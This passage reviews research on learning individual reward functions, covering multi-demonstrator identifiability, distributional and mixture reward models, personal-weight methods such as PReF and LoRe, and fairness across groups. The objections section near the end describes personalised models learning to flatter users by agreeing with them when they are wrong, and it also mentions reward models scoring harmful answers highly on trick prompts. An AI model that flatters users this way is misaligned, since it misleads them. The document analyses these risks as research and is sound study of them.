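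Chen and colleagues then asked ten students to guide a robot arm through three table tennis strokes. After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls. The researchers had told the students which stroke to use and had given the algorithm the stroke labels, so the experiment shows that the method can learn known styles from people but does not show that it can discover what each person prefers.

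### Recent work on drivers and mice

*HAD-Gen* (2025) first groups vehicles by driving style, then infers one reward function for each group. This is simpler than doing both together, but it can mistake circumstances for preferences. For example, Ruth would look cautious in a traffic jam. *SocialTraj* (2025) gives each vehicle its own parameter for how the driver trades off safety, efficiency and comfort, instead of grouping vehicles. It updates a probability distribution over this parameter as the vehicle moves.

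A driver's aims can also change during a trip. The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) lets the reward function switch partway through a demonstration, whereas Babeş-Vroman and colleagues assign each whole demonstration to one cluster.

Many such methods have trouble with realistic data. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), a review, reports that most of them work only when a limited set of discrete states can describe a situation. One study that sorted students by their learning behaviour used 17 discrete features. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses neural networks to learn features that all the reward functions share, but tests this only on simulated tasks.

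*MA-UITD* (2026) infers a separate reward function for each of two mice that must go to the same place to earn a reward. With training, one mouse in each pair came to lead and the other to follow, and in the example pair, the inferred reward functions clearly differed. To get usable answers, the researchers let the rewards depend only on each mouse's position and the distance between the two. Nobody knows the true reward functions, so the study doesn't test whether the inferred ones are accurate. A mouse that stays near its partner may like company, or may just expect the partner to lead it to the reward.

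### Using many demonstrators to find one reward function

Researchers can also use several demonstrators to resolve this kind of ambiguity, by assuming that they all want the same thing and differ only in their circumstances. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, first show how much a single demonstrator leaves open. Suppose the learner knows exactly how a noisily rational demonstrator behaves, through the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. The reward functions that fit are

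r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

where λ is the amount of randomness in the person's choices, γ is how much they value the future, and T gives the probability of each next state s′. The learner can choose any number v(s) for each state. These numbers say how good it is to be in a state, counting everything that may follow, and the behaviour doesn't reveal them.

Observing a second demonstrator with a different discount factor γ can help identify the reward function. Suppose the fast lane gives an immediate reward r and a further reward F one step later, from arriving early. Mei, whose γ is 0.9, chooses as if the fast lane were worth 2 more than the slow one, and Jonas, whose γ is 0.5, as if it were worth 1.2 more. If they share a reward function, r + 0.9F = 2 and r + 0.5F = 1.2, so F is 2 and r is 0.2, and they drive fast mainly to arrive early. Cao and colleagues prove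 that if two demonstrators' discount factors or environments differ enough, either their behavior determines a shared reward function up to a constant or no single reward function fits them both.

In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give a test for whether two demonstrators' behavior identifies the reward function up to a constant. They stack the equations for both demonstrators in a matrix and calculate its rank, the number of independent equations. With |S| states, the reward function is identifiable in this sense exactly when the rank is 2|S| − 1. All 100 of their randomly generated cases, with 18 states each, reached the required rank of 35.

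No number of demonstrators can identify the reward function if the state includes something, such as the weather, that nobody can influence and that changes independently of everything else. Ruth's driving can't show how much she enjoys sunshine, because nothing she does affects the weather. But a learner may not need to identify the reward function. In a grid with random wind, demonstrators in four wind conditions were enough to find the best behaviour in any other, although the reward function remained uncertain. Limiting the possible reward functions can also help. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the rank was 552 and identification required 799, but the reward function became identifiable once the researchers assumed that it depended on only three known features.

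Assuming a shared reward function can also produce a precise but wrong answer. Suppose Mei values speed for its own sake at 2, Jonas values it at 1.2, and neither cares about arriving early. They make the same choices as before, so the learner still infers that F is 2 and r is 0.2. On a Sunday drive with no reason to hurry, it will predict that each of them takes the fast lane 55% of the time, but Mei would take it 88% of the time and Jonas 77%.

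A third driver might expose the mistake. If her γ is 0.7, the shared reward function implies that the fast lane is worth 1.6 more to her. If she acts as if it were worth only 0.5 more, no shared values of r and F fit all three drivers. But with a limited number of drives, even people who want the same thing won't fit the equations exactly, so the learner has to decide how much of the misfit to attribute to chance. It also has to know each driver's γ and can't assume that everyone shares its own.

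Rolland and colleagues suggest that a learner could get the same information from one demonstrator whose environment changes while the reward function stays fixed. The learner could watch Ruth drive in light and heavy traffic, on dry roads and on ice. It would have to assume that her preferences stay the same from day to day, but it would not need to assume that Omar shares them.

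## Tests of methods that fit comparisons made by people who differ

A drive home contains many choices by one driver, but a comparison between two answers contains only one choice. Most reward models are trained without data on who made each comparison, so they can't use one of Ruth's choices to interpret another. Some methods use anonymous comparisons to detect where people disagree. Others collect a few choices from each person and use them to infer what that person wants.

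### A range of scores instead of one

Distributional preference learning needs only anonymous comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved that a pooled reward model counts wins, propose it as a way to detect hidden context. In the simpler of its two versions, the network gives each answer a mean score μ and a variance v. The probability that someone prefers answer i to answer j is then

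P(i preferred to j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(vᵢ + vⱼ))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A dish that half the guests love and half hate gets a large variance, because it beats excellent dishes and loses to mediocre ones more often than any single score would predict. The categorical version gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores, so it can represent guests who fall into two camps.

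The method also measures how much hidden context matters in a whole dataset:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within an answer)

Suppose three dishes have means of −1, 0 and 1, and variances of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.8. The variance of the means and the average variance are both 0.67, so r² is 0.5, meaning that half the variation in scores comes from the dishes and half from hidden context.

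Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which people judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They trained models on each part separately, then on both together without labeling which criterion applied to each pair.

| Training data | r², mean and variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
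| Both, unlabelled | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the two instructions lowered r² in both versions, so the method detected the hidden context. But an r² value means little on its own, because 0.53 indicates mixed instructions in one version and a single instruction in the other. The test also varied the instructions rather than the people. A low r² can't show whether people want different things or just choose carelessly, because the method treats both as hidden context.

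A developer can use the range of scores to avoid answers that some people would strongly reject. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each answer by the value that it had only a 1% chance of falling below. On prompts written to trick chatbots, an ordinary reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the categorical version with this cautious scoring. The categorical version without cautious scoring did so 32% of the time, so the improvement came from the scoring. Accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66% with cautious scoring and 68% for the ordinary model. Cautious scoring suits safety, but on matters of taste, such as whether to put chilli in a dish, it would let the 2% of people who hate an option rule it out for everyone.

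The range of scores for each dish also isn't enough to plan a fair menu. Suppose Ruth values hot stew at 1 and mild at 0, and Omar the reverse. Each stew then has the same range of scores, half zeros and half ones. A method that learns only these ranges can't distinguish a week of hot stew, which suits Ruth every night, from a week that alternates between the two. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*. They accept that the problem doesn't matter when the system produces one answer at a time, but say it does when the same person has to live with a series of answers.

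### Several reward functions, weighted by the prompt

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, learn several complete reward functions from anonymous comparisons, and let the prompt x determine how much each one counts:

P(a preferred to b) = Σₖ wₖ(x) · σ(rₖ(x, a) − rₖ(x, b))

A small network, called a router, computes the weight of each reward function. For a joke request, it might give most of the weight to a reward function that favours humour, and for a tax question, to one that favours accuracy. Training fits the router and the reward functions together, with an extra term that discourages the router from relying on only one reward function.

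The prompt alone often doesn't show what the user wants, so a second stage adds context, such as an instruction to be concise. For each new comparison, it updates the weights by

new wₖ ∝ old wₖ · (probability that rₖ gave to the observed choice)^(1/τ)

where a smaller τ makes the weights change faster. With τ at 1, this is Bayes' rule. If two reward functions start with equal weights and gave the observed choice probabilities of 80% and 20%, their new weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The router then learns to predict the updated weights from the prompt and context, so it can also handle contexts it hasn't seen.

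On RPR, a dataset of answers compared on stated criteria such as clarity or humour, this method predicted the preferred answer 82.2% of the time. A single reward function did so 65.9% of the time, and a mixture with fixed weights 78.4%. The single reward function was at a disadvantage because the researchers had removed training pairs on which all the criteria agreed. When they trained on a large general dataset instead, a single reward function scored 80.0% on RPR and the full method 81.1%.

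None of these results shows that the method can discover what a person wants. Its "subgroups" are criteria, not groups of people, and the context in the tests states the criterion. If Ruth and Omar both ask for a stew recipe and say nothing else, they get the same weights. Anonymous pairs also generally don't determine which types of people exist, so the learned reward functions may depend as much on the method's assumptions as on the data.

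### A personal code inferred from a few choices

Variational preference learning does use the fact that several choices came from one person. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train two networks. An encoder reads a few of Ruth's comparisons and produces a probability distribution q over z, a short list of numbers that serves as her personal code. A reward network then takes an answer together with a code drawn from q, and returns a score. Training maximises

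E[log P(Ruth's choices | z)] − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

where p is a prior over codes for the whole population. The first term rewards codes that help to predict her choices. The second penalises codes that stray far from the prior, so that a new person's code is likely to fall in a range where the reward network has learned to give sensible scores.

Poddar and colleagues report that their method outperforms earlier ones, including distributional preference learning, by 10–25% on language tasks. The distribution q also measures the learner's uncertainty about a person, which helps the learner choose what to ask next. But comparisons don't fix the scale of a reward function, so two people's scores can differ greatly in size. This disrupts the reinforcement learning that follows, so the researchers had to rescale the scores.

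The code can also stop carrying any information. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* finds that when there are few choices per person and the reward network is very flexible, the network may learn to ignore z. Training then no longer favours different codes for Ruth and Omar, because any difference from the prior is penalised and doesn't improve the network's predictions. The method becomes an ordinary pooled reward model, although it still appears personalised.

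A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can predict a person's next choice from earlier choices included in its input, without a separate encoder. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, studied a simplified transformer with one layer. To estimate a person's weights, it averages the differences between the options, with each difference given a plus or minus sign according to which option the person chose, and multiplies the average by a fixed matrix. They prove that this estimate can be wrong for people unlike those in training, however many choices the transformer is given.

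To see why, suppose that each comparison varies either the heat of a dish or its convenience by one unit, and that everyone in training has a weight of 1 or −1 on each. For a person with weight θ, the average signed choice is tanh(θ/2), which is 0.46 when θ is 1, so the transformer learns to multiply the average by 2.16 to recover the weight. If a new person has a weight of 4 on heat and 2 on convenience, their averages are 0.96 and 0.76, and the transformer estimates weights of 2.09 and 1.65. Suppose this person compares two dishes, and the first has one more unit of heat but 1.5 fewer units of convenience. They prefer the first dish by 1 point, but the transformer predicts that they prefer the second by 0.4.

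Sun and colleagues' proof does not support their claim that adapting to unseen people from choices alone is impossible, even for more capable transformers. If people follow the Bradley-Terry formula, ordinary logistic regression on the same choices would find the correct weights. Adaptation fails in their proof because the fixed multiplication can't undo the way strong preferences flatten out.

Their remedy is to record how long people take to choose. In their model of decisions, which resembles the one from the snack experiment, the average signed choice divided by the average response time is proportional to the strength of preference. With simulated people unlike those in training, a small language model (GPT-2) correctly predicted 69% of choices without response times and 88% with them.

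They also used data from 42 real people who had chosen between pairs of foods, knowing that they would get one food from the chosen pair at random. After 16 choices from people left out of training, accuracy was 63% without response times and 71% with them. However, those people had already rated every food and the transformer was given the ratings, so it had to learn only how they dealt with the gamble, not what they liked to eat. Response times are also hard to interpret outside a laboratory, because a delay caused by slow reading or a ringing phone can look like indecision.

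### Personal weights on shared components

A simpler approach assumes that people judge answers by the same few qualities but give them different weights. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, call their version PReF. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, developed a similar method at about the same time. In both, a person's reward function is

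r(x, y) = λ₁φ₁(x, y) + λ₂φ₂(x, y) + …

where each φ is a component that scores answer y to prompt x in the same way for everyone, and the λs are that person's weights. Nobody has to name the components in advance. PReF arranges the training data in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each pair of answers, and finds the few patterns that explain most of the choices. It then adjusts the components and everyone's weights together until the observed choices are as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights. LoRe starts from an existing reward model and replaces its final layer with one that outputs several scores.

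The components aren't unique. Training could double a component and halve everyone's weight on it, or blend two components into two different ones and adjust the weights to match, without changing any prediction. The components needn't match any quality a person would recognise, although GPT-4 found some that looked like formality and length when asked to label PReF's components from examples.

After training, the components stay fixed and the learner estimates only a few weights for each new user. Suppose there are two components, detail and friendliness, and a new user, Nadia, compares three pairs of recipes. The table gives the chosen recipe's score minus the rejected recipe's score.

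| Nadia's choice | Detail | Friendliness |
|---|---|---|
| A detailed recipe over a brief one, equally friendly | 1 | 0 |
| A friendly recipe over a curt one, equally detailed | 0 | 1 |
| A detailed, curt recipe over a brief, friendly one | 1 | −1 |

PReF picks the weights that maximise

Σ log σ(λ · d) − (β/2)(λ₁² + λ₂²)

where d is one row of the table, λ · d is that row's difference in reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty there would be no answer. Weights of 2 and 1 agree with all three choices, weights of 20 and 10 make them more probable still, and so on without limit. With β at 1, the best weights satisfy

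λ₁ = σ(−λ₁) + σ(λ₂ − λ₁)

λ₂ = σ(−λ₂) − σ(λ₂ − λ₁)

The solution is about 0.69 for detail and 0.11 for friendliness. As a check, the three values of σ are 0.33, 0.36 and 0.47, and 0.33 + 0.36 = 0.69 while 0.47 − 0.36 = 0.11. Nadia seems to want detail and to care a little about tone. If she chose again between a detailed, curt recipe and a brief, friendly one, the learner would give a 64% probability to her picking the detailed one.

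After three choices, the standard error of each weight is still about 0.8, compared with 1 before she chose anything, and there is roughly a 30% chance that she values friendliness more than detail. PReF uses this uncertainty to choose its next question. Here, that question would compare a recipe that is both detailed and friendly with one that is neither, because her earlier choices give the least information about that combination. In the researchers' tests, 15 questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

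LoRe requires the weights to be zero or more and to add up to one. With the same three choices and component scores, it would put all the weight on detail, even though Nadia once chose a recipe for its friendliness. It also couldn't represent someone who dislikes friendliness, unless another component rewarded curtness.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises both methods for estimating each person's weights in isolation and treating the estimates as exact. The first criticism seems right, because neither method uses other people's weights as a starting point for Nadia's. The second applies only partly to PReF, which tracks its uncertainty when choosing questions but ignores it when scoring answers.

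### What personalising gains

Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with a pooled Bradley-Terry model, variational preference learning (VPL), and PAL. PAL, developed by Daiwei Chen and colleagues, represents each person by an ideal point and scores answers by their distance from it. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted the choices of people who weren't in the training data.

| Data | New people | Choices seen from each | Pooled | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
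|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most varied tastes | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| PersonalLLM, least varied tastes | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 93.1% | 92.8% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 20 real | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | 643 real | about 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

LoRe's advantage over the pooled model is larger when tastes vary more, as expected. But the simulation favours LoRe, because each simulated person's reward function is a weighted sum of ten existing reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes. Real people are also less consistent than simulated ones. If someone chooses the option they prefer 80% of the time, as the repeated comparisons in the study of memory suggested, even a learner with a perfect model of their preferences would predict only 80% of their choices correctly.

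The results for real people are inconsistent. On the Reddit summaries, LoRe's lead was 6.2 percentage points when the training data included 100 comparisons from each worker. With 150 (the row in the table), it fell to 2.4 points, mostly because the pooled model improved. The 10-point lead on PRISM is surprisingly large for about four choices per person. In the Xbox stories, a similar amount of history added only 1.3 points. Some of LoRe's gain might come from better shared components rather than from information about the individual. One could test this by giving every new person the average weights and measuring how much accuracy falls.

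VPL and PAL did worse than the pooled model in both table rows for real people, though both beat it on the Reddit summaries when trained on only 100 comparisons from each worker. On PRISM, VPL was right 64.6% of the time for people it had trained on but only 58.2% for new people, so it seems to have learned details of individuals that didn't carry over. Shenfeld and colleagues got better results for VPL with simulated users. After five answers from a new user, it scored 78%, about the same as PReF's 77%. After 20 answers, VPL had reached only 80% while PReF had reached 85%, so VPL may be useful early on but slow to improve with more answers. PAL scored 61%.

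The only test of PReF with real people had 28 volunteers, who each chose between two answers 30 times. PReF used the first 15 choices to estimate the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it adapted to those weights. Volunteers preferred the adapted answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This doesn't show that they preferred it because it suited them personally. If most volunteers wanted more detail, adding it for everybody would also have won. A better comparison would show each volunteer some answers adapted to somebody else.

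Another test on PRISM prompts compared PReF with instructions that the participants had written for a chatbot. Answers that followed those instructions beat the standard answer 62% of the time, while PReF's answers beat it 77% of the time after five choices and 80% after ten. But a language model judged all of these comparisons, so they show how well PReF satisfies a simulated version of each participant.

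A chatbot could also ask people what they want. Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, gave simulated users one to three hidden preferences and let language models question them before answering. Success ranged from 32% to 98% depending on the task, the topic and the number of preferences. In one example, a user who avoids spicy food asks for restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o-mini asked about dietary restrictions on its third question. Qwen2.5-7B first asked three questions about regions, dishes and festivals, and didn't reach the subject until its fifth. The tested models were small or are now old, so current ones would probably do better. The simulated users also knew their own preferences and answered truthfully, which makes the task easier than it would be with people.

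In most of these tests, the "new" people are a random half of the same population, so the results provide little evidence about people with unusual tastes. Sun and colleagues' simulations instead drew the new people from a different distribution. Without response times, accuracy in those simulations fell from 93% for familiar kinds of people to 69% for unfamiliar ones.

### One model that has to serve everybody

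Personal weights don't help when a developer can release only one model, or when several people have to share an answer. For such cases, Chakraborty and colleagues fit a reward function to each group by expectation-maximisation, the method that sorted drivers by their drives. They then train one language model π to maximise

minᵤ E[rᵤ] − w · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where rᵤ is the reward function of group u, π₀ is the starting model and w is the weight of the usual penalty for drifting. Training thus raises the reward of whichever group is worst off.

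Film reviews illustrate the problem. A majority wants positive text and doesn't care about length, while a minority wants short text and doesn't care how positive it is. One review can satisfy both groups, yet ordinary RLHF produced positive text without regard to length. A rule that prioritizes the worst-off group would reward text that is both positive and short.

The rule has to compare rewards between groups, but comparisons of answers don't supply a common scale or a common zero. Suppose Ruth's group scores hot stew at 2 and mild at 0, and Omar's group scores mild at 1 and hot at 0. Without the penalty for drifting, the rule serves hot stew a third of the time, which gives both groups an average score of 0.67. Adding 5 to both of the scores from Omar's group changes none of its predicted choices, but that group is then never the worst off, so the rule serves hot stew every night. Someone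 has to decide what counts as zero for each group, which is a normative assumption.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues don't combine the groups straight away. Their method, Pareto optimal preference learning, looks for a varied set of reward functions, each of which agrees with as many comparisons as it can without contradiction. It borrows a procedure from evolutionary computing:

1. Create many random reward functions.
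2. Put the comparisons in a random order.
3. Go through them one by one, each time discarding the reward functions that rank the pair wrongly. If all of them do, keep them all.
4. Stop when one is left, and save a copy.
5. Repeat steps 2–4 with new orders until there are enough copies, change each copy slightly at random, and start again from step 2.

If one of Ruth's comparisons comes first, the procedure soon eliminates reward functions that suit Omar, and a different order can have the opposite effect. A small group's choices will sometimes come first, so the larger group doesn't always outvote it.

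In a simulated maze where one group preferred to leave by the top door and the other by the bottom door, the method found a good policy for each group. A rival method that repeatedly trained policies on all the comparisons found a good policy for only one of the groups. On the same trick prompts as before, the first method's reward functions preferred the harmful answer 18% of the time on average. The rate was 15% when the researchers gave each answer a score near the bottom of the range across reward functions, close to the 13% for the categorical version of distributional preference learning.

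The paper proves that, without noise, the best policy for each group will be among those that no other policy improves on, but not every such policy is best for some group. Because the comparisons are anonymous, a reward function that agrees with Ruth about heat and with Omar about price can also remain a candidate, even if nobody has that combination of tastes. Careless choices can also look like the choices of a small group. To find out which reward function suits Omar, the developer still has to ask him for a few comparisons.

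### What a learner can still get wrong about an unusual person

Methods that give people separate reward functions reduce the error from pooling their comparisons. Whether these methods also reduce projection depends on what the learner assumes when it estimates each person's preferences, and none of these studies measured that directly.

PReF's penalty on large weights works like a prior centred on zero, so its starting estimate is that Nadia doesn't care about either component. A developer might prefer to start from the average user. Suppose earlier users had an average weight of 0 on detail and 1 on friendliness. With an equally strong prior centred on those values, Nadia's three choices give an estimate of 0.81 for both weights. The learner would then predict that she is equally likely to choose a detailed, curt recipe or a brief, friendly one, even though she chose the detailed one the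 only time she faced that choice. The arithmetic would be the same if the 0 and 1 came from the learner's own preferences, and further choices would correct the estimate either way.

They wouldn't correct a missing component. Suppose another new user, Leo, is allergic to nuts and picks whichever recipe has none. If few people in the training data had allergies, no component will represent nuts, so Leo's answers to the three questions Nadia was asked will depend on something the model leaves out. Six of the eight possible sets of answers fit some pair of weights perfectly, so if his answers are effectively random, there is a 75% chance that he will seem to have clear views about detail and friendliness. After many choices, his estimated weights would drop towards zero, wrongly suggesting that he cares little which recipe he gets.

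The base model limits which components a learner can find. LoRe, as tested, and MiCRo both keep an existing reward model frozen and learn only new combinations of the features it computes. If the base model leans towards freedom over love, as the Llama-based reward models did, the components may have the same lean. A user who is asked to choose between the two could shift the weights away from that lean, but four choices between recipes won't. A researcher could measure this by building LoRe on two base models, training both on the same comparisons, and estimating the same new users' preferences with each. Differences between the estimates that shrink as users supply more choices would point to the prior, while those that remain would point to the components.

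Language models can also influence these methods through the training data. PReF needs many people to judge the same pairs, and such data are scarce, so Shenfeld and colleagues had language models play users with assigned traits, such as a taste for brevity. They learned the components from these simulated users' judgments, then used them with the 28 volunteers. The components may therefore reflect a language model's predictions of what people with those traits would choose. The simulated people in PersonalLLM raise a similar doubt, because the reward models behind them were built on Llama, Gemma and other base models and may have inherited those models' leanings.

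### Objections to personalising

Personalising requires some record of what each person chose, and the weights estimated from those choices can reveal private information. If one component separates religious from secular answers, a person's weight on it allows a fair guess at their religion. Poddar and colleagues point out that their method needs only a few choices and no demographic information, but the personal code could still encode a person's religion or politics. This risk can be partly reduced because the shared components don't change when a new user arrives. A phone could estimate and store its owner's weights without the company seeing the choices. Training the components does require choices grouped by person, though an arbitrary number can replace each name.

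Flattery is harder to deal with. If someone keeps choosing answers that agree with them, the learner is trained to agree even when they are wrong. Pooled reward models already favour agreement to some extent, but a personalised one can learn who likes it most. The developer could limit personal weights to matters such as length and tone, and give accuracy the same weight for everybody. Most people in the PRISM study said accuracy mattered to them, so few would object in principle. But this only works if accuracy and agreement are in separate components, and learned components may blend them. The developer also has to decide which of a person's preferences the model should satisfy, which is again a normative assumption.

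Shen and colleagues also worry that some of their learned reward functions may represent harmful or malicious preferences. They suggest testing each function on safety datasets, switching off any that reward answers people had rejected as unsafe, and having people inspect the answers each one scores highly. But if a harmful preference shares a reward function with a harmless one, switching that function off removes both.

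A personalised model might also entrench people's views. If Omar chose mild recipes in his first week, the model offers him mild recipes, he chooses among those, and its estimate that he likes mild food becomes more certain. He may have changed his mind without getting a chance to show it. Asking him about the preferences the model is least certain of doesn't solve this, because its uncertainty is low for the preference that has changed. The model could give old choices less weight, or occasionally offer a recipe it predicts he will reject. Either change would make its answers slightly worse on average if his tastes are stable.

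Pooling affects people's views too, since it offers Omar whatever most people choose. For dinner, his past choices are probably a better guide. The case for personalising is weaker in politics, because people who disagree have to live under the same laws. A model that gives each of them a different account of the facts also makes it harder for them to argue about the same thing.
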